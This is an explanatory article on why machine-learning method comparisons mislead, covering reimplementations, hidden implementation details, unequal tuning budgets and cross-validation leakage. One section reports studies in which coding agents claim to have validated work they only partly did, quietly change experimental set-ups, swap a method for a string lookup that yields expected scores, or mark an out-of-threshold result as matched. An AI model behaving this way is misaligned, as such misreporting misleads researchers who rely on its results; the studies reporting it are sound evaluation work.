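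A port can differ significantly from the original code on one dataset but not on another. On Cora, a second collection of scientific papers, the two versions differed significantly at four of the five sizes. With 90% of the data, the original code averaged 0.871 and the port 0.913. On a third collection, Pubmed, they did not differ significantly at any size.

A test that finds no difference between two versions does not establish that they are the same, especially when each has been run only a few times. With three seeds per version, the smallest p-value the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can produce is 0.1, so every port, however bad, would pass at a threshold of 0.01.

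### Checking the evaluation before the training

If the developers have released their trained weights, running them through the new evaluation code is a useful extra check. Any discrepancy with the published results must then come from the evaluation, because the training is the original one.

Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, tested the released weights of LeWorldModel, which learns to predict how a scene changes in response to actions and uses the predictions to plan. In its simplest task, a dot must move through a door between two rooms, and the original paper reports that the model reaches about 87% of its goals. The released weights reached 84% (42 of 50) under the settings in the code repository, where the goal is 25 frames ahead, but only 14% under the settings in the paper's appendix, where the goal is 100 frames ahead. Anyone who had followed the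 appendix and tested only their own model would probably have blamed the model for the low score.

An earlier attempt had produced 46% and passed all the automatic checks. Singh became suspicious because the planner kept overshooting its goals. The new code was supplying the actions at the wrong scale.

Singh also checked the simulated rooms. Placing the dot at recorded positions gave images identical to the recorded ones, and replaying recorded actions gave the same path. Singh took this precaution because earlier planning tests of three trained models had used a low-resolution copy of the environment that looked nearly the same, which made all their results worthless.

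Singh compared 40 elements of the re-implemented training code with the original source, and only 24 matched exactly. The four deviations that mattered most involved details that are not in any released configuration file. In the worst one, Singh's first version gave LeWorldModel, which processes every fifth frame, only one of the five actions taken in between. The original code gives it all five. The typical error in the implied movement was about twice as large as the movement itself.

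After Singh corrected all four, the prediction loss on held-out data was 36 times lower, and the new model reached 47 of 50 goals, compared with 42 for the released weights. Singh rightly doesn't call the higher score an improvement, since it comes from 50 episodes and one training seed.

Singh argues for writing new code instead of rerunning the old, because a rerun would have repeated the four undocumented choices without exposing them. Somebody building a common framework needs the original code as well, to have results to match while using the new code to find what the paper left out. The four training runs cost about $24 in rented computing, but the evaluation and checking took several hundred hours on a laptop.

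### What belongs to the method

Once a re-implementation works, its builders have to decide which settings all the methods should share. The test data, the metric and the code that computes it are easy cases, but the training recipe is harder. For example, some methods train a network to treat two distorted copies of the same photograph as alike. Without the distortions, such a method has nothing to learn from, so a framework that removes them to equalise augmentation is testing a broken method. But if a rival method could also train on distorted photographs and isn't allowed to, nobody can tell whether the method or the distortions produced the gain.

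A fair way to treat such a component is to run both methods with and without it where possible, as Moretti and colleagues did with the separate parameters in TimeMixer and iTransformer. Readers can then compare the best version of each method to see which complete recipe works best, or look at all four results to see which idea helped.

The classic example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses actions. A large update can ruin a policy, so a method called TRPO limits how far each update may move it. PPO, a later refinement, tries to get the same effect more cheaply by maximising the average of

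$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and $A_t$ is an estimate of how much better the action is than the policy's average. Once the probability of a good action has risen by the factor $1+\varepsilon$, raising it further does not increase the objective. Researchers widely credited this clipping with PPO's better results.

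Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine other changes in the standard PPO code that the PPO paper barely described or left out. The code rescales rewards, normalises the program's observations and sometimes lowers the learning rate during training, for instance. The TRPO baselines had none of this. Engstrom and colleagues ran both methods with and without such extras on three simulated walking and hopping tasks, training at least 80 agents for each figure. These are the average rewards:

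| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with extras | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO with extras | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| TRPO without | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |

The usual comparison was between PPO with the extras and TRPO without them. In that comparison, PPO leads by 470 points on Hopper. Its lead is 47 points when both methods have the extras and 99 when neither does. On Humanoid, PPO leads by 220 points in the usual comparison but trails by 224 when TRPO also has the extras.

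Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the extras matter more than the choice between PPO and TRPO, and the table supports this. They also write that the choice of core algorithm has no significant effect once the extras are equal. That seems too strong, because TRPO's lead on Humanoid is far outside the confidence intervals. The lead may be partly due to unequal tuning, because PPO used the standard set of extras, while the search for TRPO's settings also covered which extras to use.

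It is not always clear how to give two methods the same extra. PPO's code lowers the learning rate of its policy optimiser during training, but TRPO doesn't use that optimiser, so Engstrom and colleagues gave TRPO a schedule for its limit on policy change as the nearest equivalent. The extras also change how the algorithm itself behaves. The size of PPO's policy changes peaked halfway through training and then fell with the extras, but kept rising without them.

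Such details still determine results. In 2026, Singh recovered four choices from LeWorldModel's code, and without them the predictor barely improved after its first pass through the data.

### When a coding agent writes the port

AI agents can now do much of this work, so re-implementation takes people far less effort. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, gave OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.4, the text and data of four papers but not their code. The agent had to list each paper's computational claims as targets, rebuild the method and record a comparison for every target. Separate checks rejected copied figures and results without a recorded run, and the agent could not finish while any target remained unmatched.

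The agent ran three times independently on each paper and matched all 158 of its targets, but it chose both the targets and the rules for accepting a match. For one paper it listed 8 targets in two runs and 25 in the third. Hans and Bilionis therefore also applied fixed thresholds to 13 numerical claims. Across the three runs, 37 of the 39 results fell within these thresholds. One of the two exceptions had an error of 4.8% against a threshold of 1%, but the agent had still marked it as matched.

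Results inside the thresholds also varied widely between runs. One estimated coefficient was off by 7.3% in the first run, 0.14% in the second and 0.014% in the third. The source papers often leave out seeds and sampled training points, so some variation is unavoidable. Hans and Bilionis did not run the agent without their workflow, so they can't say how much the workflow helped. The source papers date from 2016 to 2023, and the model may have seen code for them during training.

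A score that matches the original is weak evidence that an agent built the right method. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 30 attempts by agents to reproduce machine-learning experiments. They report that 93% ran robustly, but only 13 were free of shortcuts. In 16 runs the agent did only part of the experiment while claiming to have validated all of it. In six it quietly changed the experimental set-up, and in five it replaced the core of the method. One agent could not get a text generator to work, so it substituted an exact-match string lookup, which produced the expected scores without any training.

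In four runs, the code was correct but the experiment was too small, which reversed the paper's conclusion. For example, U-Net lost to simpler networks. An agent that builds baselines for a common framework on a tight computing budget could make a comparison unfair in the same way, even if its code is correct.

Yu and colleagues attribute many of the incomplete runs to limits on computing. This may partly explain why their results look so much worse than those of Hans and Bilionis, whose agent had access to a cluster and was repeatedly prompted to continue. Yu and colleagues also removed their checks one at a time. Their average quality score of 44.2 fell by 0.7 points without the check on the numbers, and by 5.5 points without the check on whether the code and logs fit the paper's protocol.

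Agents also often skip comparing components. Salunkhe and colleagues found that in 63 of their 400 runs, the agent rebuilt the method without checking any part against the paper's numbers. When the rebuild succeeded, the agent had typically checked a component against a reported number before starting the compute-intensive work. The researchers did not test Claude, GPT or Gemini models.

Stronger models make such mistakes too. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) contains 75 tasks taken from researchers' unfinished projects, each with a checklist. The best of seven models, GPT-6.1-Sol, passed the whole checklist in 66.2% of its runs. One task was to repair the training code of CylindFormer, a method for aligning photographs with three-dimensional scans, while keeping to the paper that describes it. Such a repair should be easier than a port from scratch.

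After two of the repairs, training worked again: the loss looked sensible and the weights changed. One repair met all 20 requirements, but the other met 16 because the agent had changed how image coordinates map to the network's grid, how the code labels overlapping regions, and both training losses. Lin and colleagues did not measure final accuracy for either repair, so the effect of these changes on accuracy is unknown.

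In another repair of the same code, the agent kept a layer named KPConv, which is supposed to combine information from neighbouring points in the scan, but the new version processed every point separately. A simple test would have caught this by changing the input at one point and checking whether the layer's output changed at neighbouring points.

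## How unequal tuning favours one method

A correctly implemented method can still lose a comparison because researchers put little work into tuning its settings. In the invented results table at the start, limited tuning lowered the established classifier's score by 1.1 points and the new one's by only 0.4. In practice, the size of the difference depends on how many configurations researchers try for each method and how much the method's score varies between them.

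### The best of n trials

The easiest tuning procedure to analyse is *random search*, in which a researcher draws $n$ configurations at random from the search space, trains a model with each, and keeps the best one. Suppose the validation data is unlimited, so every validation score is exactly right. Let $F(v)$ be the probability that a random configuration scores at most $v$, and let $V_n^*$ be the best of the $n$ scores. The best score is at most $v$ only if all $n$ scores are, and the draws are independent, so

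$$P(V_n^*\le v)=F(v)^n,\qquad \mathbb E[V_n^*]=\int v\,\mathrm d\big(F(v)^n\big)$$

Each further trial multiplies the probability of staying at or below $v$ by another $F(v)$, which is at most 1. The expected best score therefore never falls as $n$ grows, and it rises as long as the configurations differ in quality. If their scores are uniform between $a$ and $b$, the integral comes to

$$\mathbb E[V_n^*]=a+(b-a)\,\frac{n}{n+1}$$

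If each tuning trial gives a score drawn uniformly at random between 70 and 80, the expected best score is 75 after one trial, 78 after 4 and 79.8 after 49. If two equally good methods get 4 and 49 trials, the one with 49 leads by 1.8 points on average. With scores between 74 and 76, the lead would be only 0.36 points, so unequal tuning does the most harm when the methods are sensitive to their hyperparameters.

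Using an untouched test set does not prevent this. The validation scores in the example contain no noise, so the configuration from the longer search really is better and will also do better on the test data. The mistake is to attribute that improvement to the method instead of the longer search. Real validation scores are noisy, so choosing the highest one also makes the gain look larger than it is.

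Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that papers report the expected best score for every budget up to the number of trials they ran. This needs no extra training. A researcher who has finished $N$ trials replaces $F$ with $\hat P$, the share of those trials that scored at or below a value:

$$\hat{\mathbb E}[V_n^*]=\sum_v v\,\Big(\hat P(V\le v)^n-\hat P(V<v)^n\Big)$$

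For three trials that scored 70, 74 and 78, and a budget of two, this gives $(1\cdot 70+3\cdot 74+5\cdot 78)/9\approx 75.8$. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimator is biased, tending to err on the low side, and derived an unbiased one. The bias arises because the formula assumes that trials are drawn with replacement, so a third of the pairs in this example consist of the same trial twice. Averaging the better score over the three pairs of different trials gives 76.7.

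Which of two methods scores higher can depend on the tuning budget. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each for logistic regression and a convolutional neural network on a five-class sentiment classification task. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to about 10 trials and the network did for larger budgets, so researchers could honestly report either method as better.

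Dodge and colleagues also used the curves to estimate how much tuning went into published scores. An earlier paper had compared four models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Matching its published scores took about 2 random trials for a simple word-overlap baseline and about 20 for the newly proposed model. This is only circumstantial evidence of unequal effort, because the earlier paper does not describe its tuning and the estimates depend on search spaces that Dodge and colleagues had to choose themselves. Still, a large tuning budget raised all four models well above their published scores, and the leading model changed with the budget. Readers usually can't check how much tuning each method received. Of 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, 10% reported the number of trials and 8% reported the search bounds.

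### Gains that shrink when the baseline is tuned

Fine-tuning adapts a pretrained language model to a task by training it further. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, makes this cheaper by leaving each large weight matrix $W$ as it is and training two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product corrects it:

$$h=Wx+BAx$$

Here $x$ is the input of a layer and $h$ its output. The *rank* is the shared dimension of the two thin matrices, and a higher rank means more trainable numbers. Researchers have proposed many variants and reported large gains: around 10% for PiSSA on school mathematics problems, 37.2% for DoRA on commonsense reasoning, and a further 40.0% over DoRA for LoFT.

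Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, looked at how 64 papers on LoRA variants had arrived at their results. In 46 of them the learning rate was fixed, and only one paper considered learning rate, batch size and rank together. Lee and colleagues then compared plain LoRA with nine variants. They tried up to 16 learning rates per method, four for each factor of ten, and for some models they also varied the batch size and the rank. These are accuracies on mathematics problems for plain LoRA and PiSSA, using the model Gemma-3-1B and batches of 64:

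| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| 0.0002 | 17.5 | **20.7** |
| 0.00063 | **20.5** | 19.1 |
| 0.0011 | 19.8 | 15.5 |

Researchers who fixed the learning rate at 0.0002 would report a three-point gain for PiSSA, while those who fixed it at 0.0011 would report a four-point loss. The best scores, in bold, differ by 0.2 points, which is well within the variation between training runs.

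PiSSA needs a lower learning rate because it starts training from the main components of the existing weights, where the loss curves more sharply and large steps overshoot. In the classical theory, the best learning rate is inversely proportional to the largest curvature. On the model Qwen3-0.6B, PiSSA had about 10 times the curvature of LoRA and needed a learning rate about 10 times lower. The theory fits two other variants, OLoRA and LoRA-GA, less closely. They had up to 100 times the curvature but needed a rate only 18 times lower.

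With tuned learning rates, all ten methods finished within 0.84 points of each other on Qwen3-0.6B. Lee and colleagues tested only four of the variants on larger models, where the best and worst methods were 0.4 to 1.8 points apart. Some small differences may be real. For example, PiSSA trailed LoRA by up to 1.7 points on mathematics at low ranks and was slightly ahead at high ones. Lee and colleagues also point out that LoRA-One, a variant they did not test, had a reported lead of about 2% after a thorough search of learning rates. A lead of that size is believable, unlike one of 37%.

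The new methods kept more of their advantage in a study of *pretraining*, the initial training of a language model on a huge body of text. The standard optimiser for pretraining is AdamW. Papers introducing several rivals, including Muon, Mars and Sophia, claim a 2× speed-up, which means reaching the same loss in half as many steps or with half as much data. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that many such papers took AdamW's settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. A new optimiser no better than AdamW could therefore have shown a 2× speed-up just because its learning rate was better tuned.

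Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten rivals in three phases:

1. They changed one hyperparameter at a time, tried every value on a grid, and kept a change only if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until nothing helped, in six combinations of model size and amount of data.
2. In six more combinations, they continued with only those hyperparameters whose best value had shifted with model size or data. For AdamW there were four of these, and for Muon only the learning rate.
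3. They fitted a formula to the best values and used it to predict settings for models with 1.2 billion parameters, where full tuning would have cost too much. As a check, they did tune AdamW fully at that size once, and the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss.

Each optimizer's speedup over AdamW was the estimated amount of data AdamW would need to reach that optimizer's final loss, divided by the amount the optimizer had used.

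| Model size (parameters) | Highest measured speed-up over AdamW |
|---|---|
| 130 million | 1.4× |
| 300 to 520 million | about 1.3× |
| 1.2 billion | about 1.1× |

At the largest size, Wen and colleagues tested only AdamW and three rivals, and the remaining speed-up no longer improved scores on downstream tasks. On smaller models, however, Muon, Soap and similar optimisers consistently beat AdamW. Soap's developers were among the few who had tuned the AdamW baseline separately, and their claimed speed-up of 1.4× was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

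Copying one method's settings to the others can also hide a real improvement. The best weight decay, a setting that keeps the model's parameters small, was around 0.1 for the optimiser AdamW and 0.6 for another, Lion. A third optimiser, Kron, beat AdamW only when its weight decay was about 0.5.

### A dispute over which settings to tune

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a *sampler* picks one of them. A high *temperature* evens out the probabilities, which makes the text more varied but more error-prone. Many samplers therefore discard unlikely tokens. *Top-p* keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to $p$. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) proposed *min-p*, which keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the highest one. If the fraction is 0.1, the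 cut-off is 9% when the most likely token has a probability of 90%, and 2% when it has a probability of 20%.

The paper earned an oral presentation at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. It reports that min-p is superior across benchmarks and temperatures. These are its accuracies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the model Mistral 7B:

| Temperature | Top-p | Min-p |
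|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| 1.0 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | 18.4 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 |

Min-p has a large lead at temperature 1.5. But anyone who wanted correct answers and could choose the temperature would pick 0.7, where the two samplers differ by less than the standard error. Whether min-p comes out ahead therefore depends on whether temperature is fixed for the comparison or tuned like any other hyperparameter.

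*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) compares min-p with three other samplers after trying the same number of configurations for each. The researchers ran GSM8K on the base and instruction-tuned versions of nine models, using 31 temperatures and three seeds. They tried six settings each for min-p, top-p and top-k; plain temperature sampling has no other setting to vary. They then drew between 1 and 100 configurations per sampler at random, kept the best score, and averaged over 150 repetitions, which gives an expected-best-of-$n$ curve. According to Schaeffer's 2025 blog post of the same name, the sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 models, and top-p did better for the other three.

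The original experiments also tuned the methods unequally. In one experiment, which used a language model to judge creative writing, Schaeffer and colleagues counted about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p and ten times as many as for plain sampling. The original paper reported the better of two scores for min-p (52.01 instead of 50.14) and the worse of two for top-p (50.07 instead of 50.43). Using the better score for both reduces min-p's lead from 1.9 points to 1.6, so the selective reporting did not create the lead, though the paper gave no measure of uncertainty for the scores.

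Nguyen and colleagues objected that the GSM8K runs used a prompt format meant only for Llama models. Schaeffer and colleagues had copied it from the min-p team's own public notebook. When they repeated the runs with the standard format, min-p came out ahead for two models and the rest of the result stood. The revised version of *Turning Up the Heat* still claims that min-p is superior. It defends comparing samplers at fixed temperatures, arguing that users commonly choose a specific temperature. Schaeffer (2026) reports that the two teams met twice and that the min-p team made some corrections but left the central conclusions unchanged. The critique has since won an Outstanding Paper Award in the reproducibility track of NeurIPS 2026, where Schaeffer and colleagues are due to present it on 10 December, according to the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026).

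The defence has some merit. Someone who needs a high temperature for variety learns little from a tie at 0.7, and GSM8K measures only correctness. The human ratings are more relevant to that user, but they only weakly support min-p. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed the original ratings of quality and diversity, correcting for the number of tests, and found that min-p scored significantly higher in one of 12 comparisons, at a temperature of 3. They accept that min-p may sometimes help at high temperatures, but the text is considerably worse there than at normal temperatures. So the evidence doesn't show that min-p is better in general, though it could still prove better at high temperatures.

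### What counts as equal effort

Researchers who agree on which hyperparameters to tune must still decide what counts as an equal tuning budget, and every definition in use can favour one method.

Giving each method the same number of trials favours methods whose trials take more computation. In the sentiment experiment, the neural network took 39 seconds to train on a graphics processor, and logistic regression took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor. Fifty trials would take more than half an hour for the network and 78 seconds for logistic regression. A fixed number of trials also favours methods with few hyperparameters, because the same number of points covers a smaller space more densely.

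Equal *computing time* favours methods that train quickly instead. In 78 seconds, the network gets two trials. In a more realistic case, Dodge and colleagues compared three ways of giving a sentiment classifier pretrained knowledge about words. With less than 2 hours for tuning and training, simple word vectors did best. With between about 6 hours and a day, adding a pretrained network called ELMo and leaving it unchanged did best. With 10 days, fine-tuning ELMo did best. An earlier paper had recommended leaving ELMo unchanged, but that was best only for the middle budget.

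*Wall-clock time* also depends on the hardware and the quality of the code. Wen and colleagues mainly compared optimisers by how much data they needed, and report that optimisers like Muon take up to 10% longer per step. A 10% overhead would cancel a 1.1× speed-up. Hardware may even determine which method wins. Wen and colleagues used 128 chips, which need large batches to be fully used, and found Muon ahead of Mars. A parallel study by Semenov and colleagues, apparently on one to eight graphics processors and with much smaller batches, found Mars ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, and some of it to their own more thorough tuning of Muon.

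The *search space* can favour one method even if every method gets the same range and number of trials. If Lee and colleagues had tried only the six learning rates from 0.000011 to 0.0002 on Gemma-3-1B, PiSSA would have reached its best score of 20.7 and LoRA only 17.5. One warning sign is that the best value lies at the edge of the range, as it would here. A range can also be too wide. If half of the space contains only poor configurations, half of all random trials are wasted. Researchers can avoid this waste for their own method because they know where its good settings lie.

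Comparing methods only at their default settings reflects what many users do, but it can still favour one method because the defaults come from earlier tuning. In *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025) studied optimisers that estimate the learning rate during training so that users don't have to tune it. They tested them on eight tasks, including translation and speech recognition, each with a target score. With the defaults from papers and public code, only one of these optimisers reached any target, and it did so on only one task. On translation, one of them, Prodigy, scored 0.57 on a quality measure, while NadamW, a close relative of AdamW, scored 30.07.

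The first comparison favoured NadamW and AdamW. Kasimbeg and colleagues had chosen their settings by searching 200 configurations per training length for ones that worked well on all eight tasks. The learning-rate-free methods ran as published, without the learning-rate schedules that several of their developers recommend. When two of these methods, Prodigy and Mechanic, were tuned with the same search, they reached the target on four or five of the eight tasks. This made them competitive with AdamW and NadamW but not clearly better, even though they had one fewer hyperparameter to search. They also still needed someone to choose a training length for each task. Because the search and the final test used the same eight tasks, it is unknown how well any of these settings would work on other tasks.

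*Human skill* is the part of tuning effort that is hardest to equalise, because it leaves no record. Even an automatic search needs a person to choose the search space. Kasimbeg and colleagues point out that this turns the problem of finding good settings into the problem of finding a good space. A well-known method benefits from years of other people's experience with its settings, while a new method benefits from the months its inventor has spent with it.

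Dodge and colleagues doubt that any simple procedure can make a comparison fair, and they focus on reporting how much tuning each method received. Under one of their rules, a win by the method with the smaller tuning budget stands, since more tuning would only have widened its lead. If the other method wins, the reader can't tell whether the method or the extra tuning made the difference. For researchers who can do more tuning, the best approach is probably that of the LoRA study, which searches a range wide enough for each method's score to peak inside it and reports the full curves, so readers can see what they would get with a smaller budget.

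### Why researchers tune their own method harder

Most unequal tuning needs no dishonesty. *A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences* (Boulesteix and Eugster, 2012) describes how researchers develop a method by trial and error, adjusting it to the datasets they have at hand. Those months of adjustment are tuning, although no paper counts them as trials. Researchers also search stubbornly for a programming error when their own method does badly, but tend to accept the result when a rival does slightly worse than expected. The researchers whose contrastive loss used only 16 of 496 available pairs would probably have found that error in a method of their own. Researchers may also unknowingly give a rival poor settings, or pick a variant of it that experts know to be weak.

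Selective publication makes the problem worse. Boulesteix and Eugster imagine ten teams with the same idea, which does not work. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing, one gets lucky, and one keeps adjusting the method until it beats existing methods on the team's datasets. The literature then contains two successes and no failures. Something like this may have happened in the classification of gene-activity data, where almost all of the hundreds of papers published over twelve years claimed to beat the existing methods.

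Boulesteix and Eugster call for *neutral comparison studies*, which meet three conditions. The article's main purpose is to compare methods, and it introduces no new one. Its authors are reasonably neutral, which someone who published one of the methods six months earlier probably is not. They also choose the datasets, methods and evaluation criteria rationally. Medicine already works like this to some extent. A medical literature made up only of small early trials by each drug's inventors would be unacceptable, but journals that publish new data-analysis methods often consider large comparisons not worth publishing.

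Neutral researchers may know none of the methods well and so tune all of them badly. Boulesteix and Eugster advise them to set hyperparameters by "standard practice rules", which looks risky after more recent studies. Using the GPT-3 learning rate for AdamW was standard practice, for example, and it halved the speed of the baseline. Critics may also be biased, since a paper that overturns a celebrated result gets attention too. According to Schaeffer, the min-p critique began when a doctoral student who had tried for three months to improve on min-p concluded that careful selection of results could make any sampler the winner. Such selection can just as easily make a method lose, and the best protection against both is to publish the complete search, as Schaeffer and colleagues did.

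### Baselines that nobody built

Unequal tuning is most extreme when a paper leaves out a strong simple baseline, which then gets no trials at all. The classic example comes from recommender systems, which predict what a user will want to buy or watch. In 2019, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach re-examined neural recommenders and found that simpler heuristic methods could often beat six of the seven that were reproducible. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites this result and a more recent one from biology. In 2025, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested seven deep-learning models that predict how cells respond to genetic changes, and none outperformed simple baselines.

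Ellington and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Opus 5, build the missing baselines. They took 36 prediction tasks from articles published between January 2024 and September 2026 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals, each of which presented a new deep-learning method. For each task, the agent received the training data and the test inputs, but not the test answers. It had to write one script that ran within 30 minutes, with no graphics processor and no pretrained weights. Ellington and colleagues repeated this five times per task and measured how much of the published method's advantage over a trivial predictor, such as always guessing the average, the baseline recovered:

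$$\text{strength}=\frac{M_{\text{baseline}}-M_{\text{trivial}}}{M_{\text{deep}}-M_{\text{trivial}}}$$

If the trivial predictor scores 50, the deep-learning method 90 and the baseline 88, the strength is 38/40, or 95%. The strength depends heavily on the choice of trivial predictor. With one that scores 80, the same baseline would have a strength of 8/10, or 80%.

The median strength across the 36 tasks was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. On 12 tasks, the median baseline matched or beat the published method. In 23 of the 180 attempts, the agent produced no usable predictions, and counting these as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% without changing the median. The baselines recovered less than half of the advantage on six tasks, all of which supplied raw sequences, structures or atomic coordinates instead of ready-made features. However, the agent did well on some other tasks of that kind.

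The baselines were "simple" only in that the agent had limited time and hardware. Its instructions were to produce a reasonable baseline, and more than half of the 157 successful scripts used gradient-boosted trees, a strong standard method for tabular data, while 47 used a neural-network library. In most tasks the agent could read the published score in the documentation, and some of the datasets may have been in its training data. Its results were compared with the published scores without rerunning the deep-learning methods, and each task used a single split of the data.

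A baseline that matches a more elaborate method after 30 minutes on an ordinary processor casts real doubt on the need for that method, at least for accuracy. If the baseline falls slightly short, the result shows much less, because a longer search might have closed the gap. On a set of nine tasks, four of which were also among the 36, a single attempt reached a mean strength of 0.88, and five hours of repeated improvement reached 0.96. The difference was not statistically significant, and in two of the five-hour attempts the agent had used published scores to estimate its performance.

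## What goes wrong when hyperparameters are tuned on one fold

A comparison with equal tuning budgets can still be unfair, depending on which data researchers use to score the trials. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 labelled examples in five folds of 200 and wants a cross-validation score for a method with 50 candidate configurations. Tuning separately in each of the five splits takes 250 training runs, plus five for the final scores. Tuning only in the first split and reusing the chosen configuration in the other four takes 50 runs, plus the same five. This shortcut can go wrong in two ways.

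*Noise* arises because 200 validation examples are a small sample. Some configurations do well on them by luck, and the researcher may pick one of those over a better one. *Leakage* means that information about the test examples reaches the process that builds the model. When the researcher moves on to the second split, the test fold consists of examples already used in the tuning. Leakage does harm mainly because of noise, which is harmful even on its own. If the validation score were perfectly reliable, the researcher would have picked the best configuration whichever examples the score came from.

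### Which of the five scores stay clean

A score is clean if the researcher used none of its test examples to choose the configuration. In the first split, fold 1 is the test data and folds 2 to 5 are the training data. The researcher can tune on this split in two ways.

One approach is to set aside an inner validation set, say 200 of the 800 training examples, chosen at random. The researcher trains 50 models on the other 600, keeps the configuration that does best on the 200, retrains it on all 800 and scores it on fold 1. Fold 1 played no part in the tuning, so this score is not biased by it. In the second split, however, the test data is fold 2, and the researcher has already used about 50 of its examples to choose the configuration and the other 150 to train the candidates. The same is true of folds 3, 4 and 5 when they become the test data.

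The other way is to use fold 1 itself as validation data. The researcher trains 50 models on folds 2 to 5, scores them all on fold 1, and reports the best score as the result of the first split. That score is too high on average because it is the largest of 50. The scores on folds 2 to 5 are not entirely free of bias either, because the 50 models were trained on those folds, but the bias should be small.

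| Test fold | Inner validation part | Fold 1 as validation data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | clean | the very score that picked the winner |
| 2 to 5 | a quarter of each fold helped pick the winner, the rest trained the candidates | all of each fold trained the candidates |

Tuning on the inner validation part therefore leaves only one of the five scores clean, and tuning with fold 1 as validation data leaves none. A separate test set outside all five folds would give a clean score in both cases.

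The distinction between using cross-validation to choose a model and using it to assess one is old. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* credits the statistician Stone with first drawing it clearly. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) warns that test folds used to choose between models essentially become part of the training data.

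Researchers still tune hyperparameters once and reuse them across folds. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) uses ten-fold cross-validation but tunes only the elastic net separately inside every fold. Its random forest and gradient-boosting models need more computation, so it tunes them once per survey question on a predefined training sample and keeps those settings in all ten folds. The paper describes this procedure openly, and the description suggests that the folds include respondents from that sample. If so, the two tree-based models have a slight advantage over the elastic net.

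*Information Flow and Market Risk* (2026), which forecasts stock volatility, also tunes once, but it avoids the leak by choosing each configuration on the first 252 observations and keeping it fixed for all later refits. The choice is still noisy, because one of the training sets used in tuning for the longest forecasts has only 41 observations. The paper also acknowledges that settings chosen on early market data may not stay the best.

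### How good the best of 50 looks by luck

Suppose all 50 configurations have a true accuracy of 80%. By Raschka's variance formula, an accuracy measured on 200 examples then has a standard error of $\sigma=\sqrt{0.8\times 0.2/200}\approx 0.028$, or 2.8 percentage points. If the errors of the $n$ configurations are roughly normal and any two of them have correlation $\rho$, the best score exceeds the truth on average by

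$$\sqrt{1-\rho}\;\sigma\,m_n$$

where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution, about 2.25 for $n=50$. The correlation matters because the configurations face the same 200 examples. If these happen to be easy, all the scores rise together, which doesn't help any configuration to win. Only the part of the error that the configurations do not share produces a lucky winner.

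| Configurations tried | Excess if errors are independent | Excess if errors correlate at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.3 points | 1.0 points |
| 50 | 6.4 points | 2.0 points |
| 500 | 8.6 points | 2.7 points |

The highest-scoring of 50 independent configurations appears to reach 86.4% accuracy, although all 50 have a true accuracy of 80%. Real configurations of one method usually make many of the same mistakes, so the right-hand column is often more realistic.

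Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, give a general proof that needs no normal distribution. Let $m_i$ now be the measured loss of configuration $i$, and suppose that each measurement is right on average. Then Jensen's inequality gives

$$\min_i \mathbb E[m_i]-\mathbb E\big[\min_i m_i\big]\ \ge\ 0$$

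so the lowest measured loss is, on average, no higher than the true loss of the best configuration. They list four things that determine the size of the bias: the number of configurations, the correlation between them, the sample size, and how far the best configuration is ahead of the rest. If it is far ahead, it wins whatever the noise, and the bias almost disappears.

*Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (Varma and Simon, 2006) demonstrates the problem with simulated data modelled on gene-activity studies, which measure thousands of genes in a few dozen patients. Each dataset had 6,000 features and 40 samples, split equally between two classes. The classes did not differ in any feature, so no classifier could do better than guessing. Varma and Simon tuned two kinds of classifier on at least 1,000 such datasets, choosing the settings with the lowest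 cross-validation error, and then measured the true error on 20,000 new samples.

| Classifier | Average cross-validation error after tuning | Average true error |
|---|---|---|
| Shrunken centroids | 37.8% | 50.0% |
| Support vector machine | 41.7% | 50.0% |

In Varma and Simon's experiments, the cross-validation error was over 20 points too low on more than a fifth of the datasets. They used more than one fold, so the bias does not come only from tuning on one fold.

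### What reaches the average and what a clean score hides

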